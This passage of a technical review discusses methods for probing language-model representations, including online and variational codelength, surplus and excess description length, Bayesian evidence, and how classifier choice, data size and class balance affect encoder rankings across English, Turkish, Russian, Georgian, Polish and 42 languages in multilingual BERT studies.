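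In the online code, the sender divides the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. There is no trained probe for the first block, so each label in it costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on the first block, and the sender uses that probe to encode the second. They train again on the first two blocks to encode the third, and continue to the end. The total codelength is

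L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Here is an invented example with two labels and three blocks, for representations A and B:

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 0.9 | 27 |
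| Third | 60 | 0.3 | 18 | 0.3 | 18 |
| All | 100 | | 43 | | 55 |

By the last block, the probes do equally well on both representations. A has the shorter code because a probe can learn much of the pattern from ten of its examples. Large probes that need a lot of data also predict poorly in the early blocks, which lengthens their code, so the online code penalises complexity without measuring it directly.

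Voita and Titov also use a variational code, whose length depends on the probe's weights as well as its errors. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and adds the number of bits needed to describe that distribution relative to a prior, a distribution chosen in advance. Training also removes units that the probe does not need. A probe on ELMo's first layer began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and ended with 55 and 35 units when trained on real part-of-speech tags, and with 272 and 260 when trained on random ones.

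### Ten settings and five seeds

For their main test, Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its random control labels. They tried ten MLP probes, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. The table gives the range of results across these probes, with online codelengths in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors without context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Codelength: real tags | Codelength: random tags |
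|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5–93.7 | 92.7–97.2 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 97.0–97.3 | 75.0–89.4 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten settings, but the code for the real tags is always much shorter. Codelength therefore separates real structure from memorised labels without a search for a small enough probe.

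The evidence is weaker for the comparison between layers. Layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on both accuracy and codelength in all ten settings, so changing the probe's size does not reverse either ranking. The accuracy ranking does change with the random seed. Layer 1 leads by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 leads by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The two layers' codelengths stayed well apart across all five seeds. However, layer 2 had higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, so a stable score still doesn't establish which layer is better.

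Voita and Titov write that the probe's settings do not affect the conclusions from codelength. That is true of these rankings, but the codelengths for random tags vary by up to two thirds within a layer.

They also report that their two codes agree, but on seven further tasks the codes agree on only five. The exceptions are recognising named entities and classifying the relation between two phrases. For entities, the online code is shorter on layer 2 than on layer 1 (26,000 bits to 27,000), while the variational code is shorter on layer 1 (27,000 to 30,000). The relation task shows the same split. On all seven tasks, the layer with the shortest online code also has the highest accuracy, so here the online code adds information about the size of the difference but doesn't change the ranking.

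### Block sizes, data sizes and label sets

The block sizes are a new setting, and they can change a comparison. In the three-block example, merging the first two blocks would give both A and B a codelength of 58 bits, removing A's advantage. Voita and Titov begin with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) uses nine blocks, the first with 64 examples, and averages over five seeds because the order of the examples and the random initialisation also change the codelength. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on how far an online codelength may stray from its ideal value. This limit is looser when the first block is small. It loosens in proportion to n/t₁, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the first block, which is 1,000 when the first block is 0.1% of the data.

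The total amount of data matters even more. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with different amounts of data. With 461 examples, layer 0 has the shortest code (885, against 1,009 for layer 1). With 474,838 examples, layer 1 has the shortest (52,649, against 92,403 for layer 0). The final probe's loss is lowest on layer 1 at both sizes, though only narrowly at the smaller one. Layer 0 still has the shortest code at that size because codelength includes the errors from when the probe had seen even less data.

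Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a chosen target ε:

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, and the sum continues until the loss reaches ε. More data makes the estimate more precise but does not change the quantity being estimated. With ε = 0.1, layer 1 scores 2,765 and layer 2 scores 7,070 on the large dataset. With 461 examples, no layer reaches the target, and the method gives only lower bounds. This suits small treebanks, because the researcher can see that there is too little data to decide. But the researcher must choose ε, and a target that is reachable in English may be impossible in a language with noisier labels. The score still depends on the probe's architecture and training.

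Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace ε with the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data. They designed the measure for fine-tuning language models, but the formula also works for a probe:

EDL = online codelength − n × final test loss

EDL avoids choosing a target, and dividing it by n has been suggested for comparing datasets of different sizes. That could mislead when comparing languages. As n grows, EDL approaches the surplus description length, so if the surplus description length is finite, EDL/n falls towards zero. A language with a million labelled words would score lower per word than one with 3,000, even if the property were equally easy to learn in both.

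Most multilingual work instead uses a compression score, the length of a uniform code divided by the online codelength. Astrach and Pinter used it in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) to test whether models trained to inflect words in seven languages encode features of sounds, such as voicing. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units. They present the score as comparable across languages with different amounts of data and different sets of sounds. Scores with shuffled labels stayed below 1, as expected when there is nothing to learn.

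Compression adjusts for the longer code that a longer list of labels needs, but it still depends on dataset size because the probe predicts better as it learns from more labels. In the example above, representation A has a compression of 100/43, or 2.3. If the dataset had another 100 labels, each encoded in 0.3 bits, the compression would rise to 200/73, or 2.7, with the same representation and the same probe.

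An uneven mix of labels also raises compression. If 90% of the labels are the same, a code that ignores the vectors needs only 0.47 bits per label, a compression of 2.1. Astrach and Pinter reduce this problem by giving rare labels more weight in the loss, but the weighted total is no longer the length of a real code. Their highest score in the inflection model is for sound length in Hungarian, which they suggest is partly due to the even mix of long and short sounds there.

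Published compression scores can run in opposite directions. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which adopts the method because ordinary probing results depend on hyperparameters, defines compression so that lower is better. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), the probe of a time-series model continues training from the previous block, with some older examples mixed in, instead of starting from scratch for each block. The number of older examples is a further setting that may affect the codelength.

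Codelength also sometimes fails to distinguish encoders that differ. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) probed versions of the encoder CoVe for grammatical phrases and found indistinguishable codelengths, even though the versions' own cross-entropy ranged from 1.9 to 2.5.

### Probing as inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, ask how well a representation prepares a probe to learn a task. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe would produce the correct labels if its weights came at random from a prior. For labels y, vectors h and weights w,

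p(y | h, P) = ∫ p(y | h, w) p(w | P) dw

P specifies both the probe's architecture and the prior over its weights.

The evidence penalises complexity because the probabilities of all possible labellings must sum to one. Ten words with two possible labels each have 1,024 possible labellings. If a simple probe can produce 16 of them with equal probability, including the correct one, its evidence is 1/16. A flexible probe that produces all 1,024 with equal probability has evidence of 1/1,024, and a probe too simple to produce the correct labelling has evidence of zero. The evidence therefore favours the simplest probe that can produce the correct labelling.

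These values also correspond to codes of 4 and 10 bits. The probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the labels before it, so the negative logarithm of the evidence is an online codelength with one label per block. The researcher must choose a prior instead of block sizes.

The same calculation selects the probe. For each representation, Immer and colleagues compare a linear probe with MLPs of one and two hidden layers, each with 100 units. During training, they also adjust the strength of the weight penalty in each layer to raise the evidence. The representation's score is the highest evidence any of these probes reaches, so BERT and fastText can get different probes. The method needs no validation data. Since nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a neural network, they approximate it.

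Immer and colleagues tested tagging, tense, number, case and dependency labelling in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese, plus four sentence tasks in English. FastText ranks above BERT for tense, and BERT ranks above fastText for case in every language except Turkish. BERT also leads on dependency labelling in every language. In Turkish, fastText leads on all the single-word tasks. Immer and colleagues attribute this to Turkish words having many meaningful parts, since fastText builds its vectors from pieces of words. FastText's lead in Turkish tagging also appears in all three Pareto measures and in the earlier estimates in bits, which makes it unusually robust, although all of these studies used Universal Dependencies data.

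For most of these tasks, the best probe for a trained representation has a hidden layer, so using only linear probes could have changed the comparison. Linear probes can also be too complex. In German tagging with BERT, for example, a linear probe with a weak penalty fits its training data much better than its test data.

The random vectors never beat the trained ones, which Immer and colleagues count as a success. But this baseline is easier to beat than those in some earlier studies, because it draws a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors do not identify the word. The encoder T5 ranks first on the sentence tasks, but on two of them, BoolQ and RTE, the evidence is only slightly higher than for random vectors. The best probes on those two tasks may have learned only to guess the most common answer, so the rankings there mean little.

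The prior is the main remaining choice. Pimentel and colleagues object that a researcher can always alter it to favour certain probes. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) similarly argues that, for Bayesian evidence in general, the prior implicitly defines what counts as complex, and that this definition may not suit the task. Adjusting the penalty strength reduces the problem, but the form of the prior and the list of architectures stay fixed. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that researchers cannot use a single number to test competing explanations of how a representation makes a task easier.

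Evidence is no easier than codelength to compare between languages. Immer and colleagues average it over the examples, but a larger dataset still gives the probe more examples to learn from, and a larger label set makes each label harder to predict. They also drop any label with fewer than 20 examples in the training or test data, which can leave a small treebank with fewer labels and so an easier task. Comparing representations within one language avoids these problems, because the examples and labels are the same for every representation.

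## Four classifiers, six training sizes and four languages

Pareto areas, codelengths and Bayesian evidence are meant to make a score depend less on one probe setting. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) instead measured how much the setting matters. They scored the same encoders with four types of classifier and six training set sizes, and checked how much the ranking of the encoders changed.

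The English tasks that Conneau and colleagues published have 100,000 training sentences each, and a parser supplied many of the labels. Most languages have neither that much annotated text nor a parser that good, so a researcher who wants to probe Georgian needs to know whether 10,000 sentences would give the same results as 100,000. Earlier work didn't settle this, since Conneau and colleagues wanted large training sets and Hewitt and Liang saw advantages in small ones.

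### The English experiment

Three of the seven encoders involve no training beyond the word vectors: the average of a sentence's word vectors, the same average joined to the maximum and minimum of each dimension, and an LSTM with random weights. The other four are InferSent, QuickThought (trained to recognise neighbouring sentences in a text), LASER (trained on translation between many languages) and BERT, whose last-layer vectors Eger and colleagues averaged. The encoders produce sentence vectors with between 300 and 4,096 dimensions.

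Six of the nine tasks come from the existing English collection: bigram shift, tree depth, sentence length, subject number, word content and top constituents. The three new tasks are to predict whether a sentence contains a passive, whether its subject and verb agree, and how far apart the subject and verb are. To make the agreement task, Eger and colleagues took sentences with common verbs and changed the verb to another form in half of them.

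The classifiers are logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest and naive Bayes. A random forest trains many decision trees, each of which sorts vectors by whether particular numbers exceed a threshold, and combines the trees' predictions. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each number in the vector as if the numbers were independent of each other once the label is known.

Eger and colleagues tuned the weight penalty for logistic regression, the hidden size, dropout and penalty for the MLP, and the maximum tree depth for the random forest. A lack of tuning alone therefore doesn't explain why these three disagree. They did not tune naive Bayes, but its independence assumption is probably a bigger handicap, because the numbers in an encoder's vector are usually correlated.

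Each of the four classifiers was trained on sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples and tested on 10,000. The four classifiers and six training sizes give 24 settings per task, and 1,512 scores across all encoders and tasks.

### Agreement between settings

For each task, a setting produces a list of seven scores, one per encoder. Eger and colleagues calculated the correlation between the lists from two settings and averaged it over the nine tasks. The table gives the average of these correlations over all pairs of training sizes, and the lowest correlation for any pair.

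| Classifiers compared | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.790 | 0.481 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.640 | 0.406 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.632 | 0.492 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.320 | 0.029 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.236 | −0.043 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.197 | −0.057 |

For comparison, when only the training size changes, the agreement between logistic regression's results averages 0.805 and falls to 0.502 for the worst pair of sizes. Switching from logistic regression to an MLP therefore affects the results hardly more than changing the amount of data. Switching to a random forest affects them considerably more, and if one researcher used logistic regression and another used naive Bayes, their comparisons of the same seven encoders could be almost unrelated.

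These averages are probably somewhat too low. Before averaging, Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2, meaning that unrelated lists would produce a correlation at least that strong more than 20% of the time. With seven encoders, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to avoid being set to zero, so if two classifiers correlated at 0.5 on all nine tasks, their reported average would be 0. The rule affects the naive Bayes averages most, because many of those correlations must have been weak.

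### The region of stability

Since nobody knows the true ranking of the encoders, Eger and colleagues looked for settings that agree with the majority. Suppose, in an invented example, that six settings rank three encoders A, B and C on one task:

| Setting | Ranking | Rank correlation with A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 10,000 examples | A, B, C | 1 |
| Logistic regression, 100,000 | A, B, C | 1 |
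| MLP, 10,000 | A, B, C | 1 |
| MLP, 100,000 | B, A, C | 0.5 |
| Random forest, 100,000 | A, C, B | 0.5 |
| Naive Bayes, 10,000 | C, B, A | −1 |

The order A, B, C has an average correlation of 0.5 with the six settings. The other five possible orders each average 0.25 or less, so A, B, C is the majority ranking. A setting's score is its correlation with the majority ranking if that correlation is at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Here the first three settings score 1 and the other three score 0.

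With seven encoders, the threshold is more forgiving. Three separate pairs of neighbours can swap places and the correlation is still 0.89. A setting's stability is the sum of its scores over the nine tasks,

μ(c, s) = Σ ρ(r_cs, r_max)

where r_cs is the ranking from classifier c with s training examples, r_max is the majority ranking for the task, and ρ is their rank correlation. The highest possible value is 9.

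Logistic regression with 10,000 examples scored highest, at 7.6, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3), the random forest with 100,000 (7.2), and the MLP with 20,000 (7.0), 30,000 (7.0) and 10,000 (6.9). Eger and colleagues call this group a "region of stability" and especially recommend logistic regression with 10,000 examples. Its lead is small, so the case for preferring it to an MLP with 20,000 examples is weak. Naive Bayes was the least stable.

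They also compared training sizes within each classifier. The most stable sizes were 10,000 and 20,000, and the least stable were 2,000 and 100,000, the latter being SentEval's default. This may be partly due to the choice of sizes, because the smallest and largest sizes on any list are, on average, further from the rest than those in the middle. If the list had run from 20,000 to a million, 100,000 would have been in the middle and might have looked stable. Some results did favor 100,000. The random forest was most stable there, and it was the only size at which naive Bayes agreed acceptably with logistic regression.

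The result also depends on which classifiers were included. Logistic regression is an MLP without the hidden layer, and the two account for half of the 24 settings, so they strongly influence the majority ranking. A study with one linear classifier and several kinds of decision tree might have found a different stable region.

Eger and colleagues say their approach is like measuring agreement between human annotators, and warn readers not to mistake the region of stability for a "region of truth". Annotators can agree because they share a bias, and so can classifiers. For example, the longest vectors in this study have nearly 14 times as many numbers as the shortest, so if most of the classifiers do better with longer vectors, they will tend to agree on a ranking that partly reflects length.

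### The same setting in Turkish, Russian and Georgian

Eger and colleagues then probed three more languages using logistic regression with roughly 10,000 examples, still tuning the penalty. They had seven of the tasks in Turkish and Russian and five in Georgian. They asked whether the properties that are easy to decode from a given encoder in English are also easy to decode in the other language, and whether the encoders that do well on a task in English also do well on it in that language.

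X-Probe, by contrast, had examined whether Russian scores were lower than English ones. A correlation does not measure such differences in level. If parser errors lower every encoder's Russian score by six points, the correlation with English stays the same.

On both questions, the correlations between English and the other three languages, Turkish, Russian and Georgian, were mostly zero or weakly positive. Only the averaged word vectors correlated positively with English in more than one of the three. Bigram shift was the only task that correlated positively for every pair of languages, and subject–verb agreement correlated negatively between English and Turkish. The results for Turkish, Russian and Georgian agreed with one another better than any of them agreed with the results for English.

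Eger and colleagues note that English has little inflection and a fixed word order, and conclude that probing results transfer better between languages with similar grammar. They add that the finding "challenges our identified region of stability". They had chosen logistic regression with 10,000 examples because its results agreed with those of most settings in English. That is a reason to use it in Turkish only if English results are a guide to Turkish ones, and they had just found that the rankings often did not carry over.

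Repeating the comparison of settings in each language would be a more direct test. The Turkish datasets are too small for training sets of 20,000 or more, but most tasks have enough data to run all four classifiers on, say, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Without that experiment, nobody knows whether the chosen setting is stable in Turkish. The weak correlations could mean that the encoders really rank differently there, or that this setting gives an unusual Turkish ranking.

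### Few points and unequal data

Seven points are very few for a correlation. If the measured value is 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, or from moderate disagreement to near-perfect agreement. The Georgian comparison across tasks has only five points. Eger and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of encoders is a limitation and that the results may depend heavily on which encoders they chose.

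The paper states the rule about p-values only for the English analysis, but it probably applies the rule between languages too, because real data rarely produce a correlation of exactly zero. If so, a reported zero could be any correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55. Even if the true correlation between English and Turkish were 0.6, roughly four in ten samples of seven would count as zero.

The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to how an encoder treats a language. The English word content task has 1,000 possible words, but Eger and colleagues reduced this to 30 in the other languages because they had less data. With 10,000 examples, there are about ten sentences per word in English and several hundred in the others. One such task can greatly lower a correlation. If an encoder scores 60, 60, 80, 85, 60 and 50 on six tasks in both English and Turkish, but 20 on English word content and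 70 on Turkish word content, the correlation over the seven tasks is 0.47. This would count as zero, although the encoder's scores on the other six tasks are identical in the two languages.

Class balance is an even more serious problem for the comparison of encoders. The English datasets for subject number and voice have equal numbers of both labels. In Turkish, the more common label outnumbers the other by 5 to 1 for subject number and 6 to 1 for voice. Eger and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance in English alone by training on sets with ratios of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The results still correlated with the balanced ones at 0.6 to 0.8 for bigram shift and subject–verb agreement, but the correlation was typically zero for subject number and voice. Imbalance alone can therefore remove the correlation within English on the two tasks where the Turkish data are most unbalanced, so a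 zero correlation between English and Turkish on these tasks is no evidence that the languages differ.

Bigram shift, sentence length and subject–verb agreement have the best-matched data, with around 10,000 examples and nearly equal classes in all the new languages. On bigram shift, the encoders' scores correlate across all four languages. On subject–verb agreement, they correlate negatively between English and Turkish, which neither data size nor class balance can explain. This is probably the study's best evidence for a real difference, though it rests on one task and seven encoders. The task may also be harder in Turkish, where verbs have many more forms than in English.

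Some of the encoders also differed between languages. Eger and colleagues trained InferSent for Russian, Turkish and Georgian on machine-translated sentences, and the translation system did much worse in Georgian than in the other two when tested against reference translations. The Georgian InferSent is therefore a different network trained on poorer text. The three languages also share features of the set-up that English lacks, such as the 30-word version of word content and the translated training data, which may partly explain why their results agree better with each other than with English.

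### English and Polish

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019), in *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, at least for Polish. They found that sentence encoders mostly score alike in English and Polish, and that scores in the two languages correlate highly for every encoder and almost every probing task.

They matched the data much more carefully. The sentences for both languages came from one collection of nearly four million translated sentence pairs, so that genre and style would be similar. They parsed both languages with the same parser design, used one set of rules to obtain the labels, and balanced the classes. They left out bigram shift because Polish word order is fairly free. When they swapped words in a Polish test sentence, speakers accepted most of the results.

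The two studies also used different probes:

| | Eger and colleagues | Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with English | Turkish, Russian, Georgian | Polish |
| Probe | Logistic regression, tuned penalty | MLP with 50 hidden units for every task |
| Examples | About 10,000 in most datasets, 1,642 in the smallest | 75,000 for training |
| Source of sentences | Different for English and the other languages | One parallel corpus |
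| Class balance | Up to 6 to 1 | Balanced |
| Words in word content | 1,000 in English, 30 elsewhere | 750 in both |
| Encoders in the comparison | 7 | 8 |

In Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska's published scores, the eight encoders rank similarly in English and Polish on eight of the nine probing tasks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on each. The exception is sentence type (whether a sentence is a question, a command or something else), where the correlation is 0.26. All eight encoders score between 96.0% and 97.8% on that task in English, so tiny differences determine their order.

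The agreement between English and Polish is stronger without the two of the eight encoders that could have inflated it. Both come from COMBO, the parser that produced the labels, and Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska themselves describe this as a kind of information leak. COMBO's vectors score highest on most of the grammatical tasks in both languages. The other six encoders rank in exactly the same order in English and Polish on five tasks, and their lowest rank correlation on any task is 0.83.

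The sizes of the gaps are less consistent. On word content, LASER leads averaged BERT vectors by 14.3 points in English and 5.4 in Polish. Fifty hidden units are few for telling 750 words apart, so imperfect tuning may have lowered some of these scores more than others and contributed to the difference. The study includes no second probe that could show this.

Eger and colleagues mention the contrast and call their own results "more intuitively plausible", because a good encoder should store the information that matters in a particular language. That gives more reason to expect an encoder to score well on different tasks in different languages than to expect a different encoder to score best in each language. Their grammatical explanation also fits Polish badly. Polish, like Russian, is a Slavic language with rich inflection and fairly free word order, so if those features caused the mismatch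 with English, Polish should have shown it too.

The better-matched data in the Polish study are a more likely explanation. The choice of probe may matter as well, but the Polish study evidently found agreement without a setting that was stable in English. It used an MLP with 75,000 examples, and the nearest setting that Eger and colleagues tested, an MLP with 100,000, is not among their six most stable. The English and Polish datasets are public, so a fairly easy experiment could separate the two explanations. A researcher could train logistic regression on 10,000 examples from each. If the rankings still agreed, neither the probe nor the training size would be the cause of the conflict.

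### Later evidence

No study appears to have repeated the full comparison of classifiers and training sizes in a language other than English, although Eger and colleagues released trained encoders that could be used to do so. Later studies are relevant to parts of the comparison.

*IndicSentEval* (Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues, 2024) also found different results for English than for six languages of India. It probed every layer of nine multilingual models in all seven languages, using logistic regression with one fixed, weak penalty. In English, sentence length was easiest to decode from the early layers of all nine models, tree depth from the middle layers, and subject and object number from the later layers. In the Indian languages, the pattern varied with the model and the language. For example, tree depth tended to be easiest to decode from the middle layers for Hindi, Kannada and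 Malayalam, but there was no clear trend for Marathi, Telugu and Urdu.

Aravapalli and colleagues suggest that models trained on around a hundred languages learn general properties but lack a deep understanding of each language. Their comparison shares some weaknesses with the earlier one. The English data come from SentEval, while the six Indian languages share about 47,000 sentences. In the bigram-shift task, they swapped words in only about 20% of the Indian-language sentences, so always answering "not swapped" scores about 80%, compared with 50% in English. They also didn't vary the penalty, so we don't know whether another setting would have produced more regular patterns.

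Small test sets could account for some of the irregularity in both studies. Zhu and colleagues measured how often a statistical test detects the difference between BERT and GloVe when a linear probe predicts tense in English. The difference was a few percentage points, and 1,024 test sentences were too few to detect it reliably, but 4,096 were enough. The Turkish subject-number dataset in the study by Eger and colleagues has 4,093 examples, including those for training, so it may well be too small to rank encoders that differ by so little.

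Zhu and colleagues also compared logistic regression with an MLP of 20 hidden units on BERT vectors. They detected no difference between the two on bigram shift, even with about 16,400 test sentences, but did detect one on sentence length. These results are consistent with the fairly high agreement between the two classifiers in the earlier study, and suggest that the effect of changing the probe depends on the task.

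The closest recent parallels come from genetics, where researchers compare models trained on DNA in the same way. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) ranks 40 such models with logistic regression and reports that the rankings stay stable with non-linear probes. In *Data-Scarce, Multi-Granular, Multimodal* (2026), a benchmark for clusters of genes, the same family of encoders stayed ahead on most tasks when MLPs replaced linear probes, but some of the individual winners changed.

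In *GENEB*, Ledneva and colleagues use a measure on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average over the 40 models fell from 0.488 with the full training data to 0.253 with ten examples per class. The loss ranged from 35% to 65% across models, so one model could score higher than another on the full data but lower on the small training sets.

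## One small probe for 247 tasks in 42 languages

The strongest evidence that a fixed setting can be harmless comes from *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023), a much wider study than any described so far. It used one small probe for 247 tasks in 42 languages. Repeating everything with four other probes changed the average accuracy by less than a quarter of a point.

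### The tasks

Each task combines a language, a part of speech (adjective, noun, proper noun or verb) and a grammatical feature (case, gender, number or tense). In the task for the tense of English verbs, for example, the probe receives the vector of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday" and should predict "past". About 60% of the tasks have only two labels. The task for the case of Hungarian nouns has the most, with 18.

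The sentences come from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, plus an Albanian treebank and some automatically annotated Hungarian text. Every task has 2,000 training, 200 development and 200 test sentences, and the most common label is at most three times as frequent as the rarest. This avoids the differences in data size and class balance that weakened the four-language comparison by Eger and colleagues. No target word occurs in more than one of the three sets, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising words.

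The number of tasks per language varies widely. Russian has 13, English has two and Persian has one. Almost a third of all tasks are in Slavic languages.

### What stayed fixed and what did not

The probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.2. Acs and colleagues trained it with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, in batches of 128, with early stopping. They averaged each result over ten runs with different random seeds.

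They applied the probe to multilingual BERT and to XLM-RoBERTa, a later multilingual transformer with a vocabulary about twice as large. Both models have 12 layers. The probe's input is a weighted sum of the outputs of these layers and the embedding layer, which supplies the first layer's input. Training sets these 13 weights along with the probe's own, so each task can draw on different layers, but the weights varied little. Ács (2025), in *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*, a dissertation by the study's first author, reports that the largest weight in any task was at most 2.24 times the smallest.

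The choice of which part of a word to probe did depend on development accuracy. Both encoders split many words into pieces and compute a vector for each piece. For every task, Acs and colleagues tried the target word's first and last pieces and kept the better one, which was the last piece in 98% of tasks.

A researcher could easily have fixed this setting at a poor value. In a separate experiment in the dissertation, the first piece was generally worse than the last for predicting grammatical features, and the difference was larger in highly inflected languages than in English. Someone who tested only English might have seen little reason not to use the first piece everywhere, which would have given the inflected languages larger tuning shortfalls.

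### Four other probes

Two of the four alternative probes were linear. One was the default probe without its ReLU, and the other had no hidden layer. The remaining two were larger MLPs, one with 100 hidden units and one with two hidden layers of 50. All four had average accuracies within 0.25 points of the default probe's on both encoders.

With the default probe, multilingual BERT averages 90.4% and XLM-RoBERTa 91.8%, a gap of 1.4 points. If a different probe raised multilingual BERT's average by 0.25 points and lowered XLM-RoBERTa's by 0.25, XLM-RoBERTa would still lead by 0.9 points. XLM-RoBERTa was also slightly ahead at every training set size from 100 to 2,000 sentences.

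Rankings of encoders with closer scores are less secure. Ács later ran the default probe on more encoders, including XLM-MLM-100 (91.5%) and the large version of XLM-RoBERTa (92.2%). The standard XLM-RoBERTa scores between them, 0.3 points from one and 0.4 from the other, so either ranking could reverse if the two scores being compared each moved a quarter of a point in opposite directions.

Acs and colleagues tested only a narrow range of probe types before concluding that accuracy "does not depend on the probe type". With at most 18 labels, a hidden layer of 50 units doesn't limit what a linear probe can express, so the two linear probes can learn the same predictions and differ only in how they train. The check also leaves out random forests and naive Bayes, which disagreed most with the other classifiers in the English experiment. The tasks also suit a small probe because 50 units are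 plenty for 18 labels, whereas X-Probe's MLP had to distinguish 1,000 words with 150 units.

### The optimiser mattered more

The study includes one more comparison of settings, which concerns the training method. AdamW is a variant of Adam that applies the weight penalty separately from the rest of the update. Acs and colleagues tried both optimisers on multilingual BERT, first with the encoder frozen and then with full fine-tuning, in which training also changes the encoder (average accuracy in %):

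| What training changes | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| The probe only | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| The probe and the encoder | 76.2 | 89.2 |

With fine-tuning, the choice of optimiser alone changed accuracy by 13 points. A researcher who used Adam for both methods would report that fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 14.2 points, while one who used AdamW would report a drop of 0.7 points. Although fine-tuning isn't probing, this result shows how much a setting can matter when training more than 170 million parameters on 2,000 sentences. The default probe has only about 40,000 parameters, which is probably one reason its settings mattered so little.

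Even with the encoder frozen, changing the optimiser moved the average by 0.5 points, while each of the four changes to the probe's type or size moved it by at most a quarter of a point. The check did not vary the learning rate or dropout, so their effects could also exceed a quarter of a point.

The choice of layer also affects the comparison between encoders. XLM-RoBERTa leads multilingual BERT by 2.2 points on the embedding layer, 0.3 on the first layer, and 1.4 on the weighted sum.

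### What an average over 247 tasks can hide

Acs and colleagues report the check on probe types only as an average over all tasks, and so does the dissertation. The average can change little even if results for individual languages change a lot, because gains and losses can cancel.

Suppose a linear probe scores two points higher than the default on all 13 Russian tasks, and two points lower on the four Turkish, five Hungarian and four Arabic tasks. The 13 gains and 13 losses cancel out, so the average does not change, but the gap between Russian and Turkish changes by four points. The average reflects the typical tuning shortfall, but not how much that shortfall differs between languages.

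Results for languages with few tasks can change even more without noticeably affecting the average. A change of 0.25 points in the average equals a total of about 62 points over the 247 tasks. Both English tasks could lose 30 points each and the average would fall by only 0.24. Nothing suggests this happened, but the average cannot rule it out. Acs and colleagues have released their data and code, so another researcher could repeat the check and report the results by language.

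The dissertation contains a real example of an average hiding large differences, though between models rather than probes. Ács gave GPT-4o the test sentences as written questions, without a probe. GPT-4o averaged 90.9%, between multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. It scored 93.0% on noun gender, compared with XLM-RoBERTa's 88.6%, but only 74.7% on verb case, where XLM-RoBERTa scored 90.9%. Across the 247 tasks, the scores of the two probed encoders correlate at 0.95, while GPT-4o's scores correlate with either encoder's at only 0.55.

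Averages for single languages are also hard to compare because they cover different tasks. English is among the five highest-scoring languages, but its only tasks are noun number and verb tense, which are fairly easy in most languages. German is among the bottom five, and its ten tasks include the case and gender of proper nouns, two of the hardest in the collection. We can therefore learn little about how well the encoders represent English and German by comparing their averages.

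### Grammatical features generalise better than languages

Acs and colleagues warn against treating languages as the natural units of comparison, based on their analysis of where in a sentence the probe's information comes from. They masked the target word and the words around it in every possible combination of nine positions, which required 512 experiments per task. From the accuracies they calculated each position's Shapley value, a measure of how much it contributes on average, which gave each task a profile of nine numbers.

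For verb tasks, most of the information tends to be in the verb itself. For Hindi noun case, about two thirds of the information is in the next word, because the small words that follow a Hindi noun determine its case.

The researchers then measured how far each task's profile is from the average profile of its group by summing the absolute differences over the nine positions. The mean distance was 0.37 when they grouped tasks by language, 0.25 by feature, and 0.26 by part of speech. A task on Polish tense, for instance, tends to resemble tense tasks in other languages more than it resembles other Polish tasks.

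The distance measure makes this result more convincing. A language has about six tasks on average, and the average of a small group is automatically closer to its members. This should have made the language groups look less varied, but they were still the most varied.

The profiles show where the information is, not how accurately the probe predicts the label, so they are not direct evidence about probe settings. But they suggest that breaking down the settings check by language might not be enough. For example, a larger probe could improve accuracy on case without affecting number, and an average over all Russian tasks would mix the two effects.

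### How much noise 200 sentences leave

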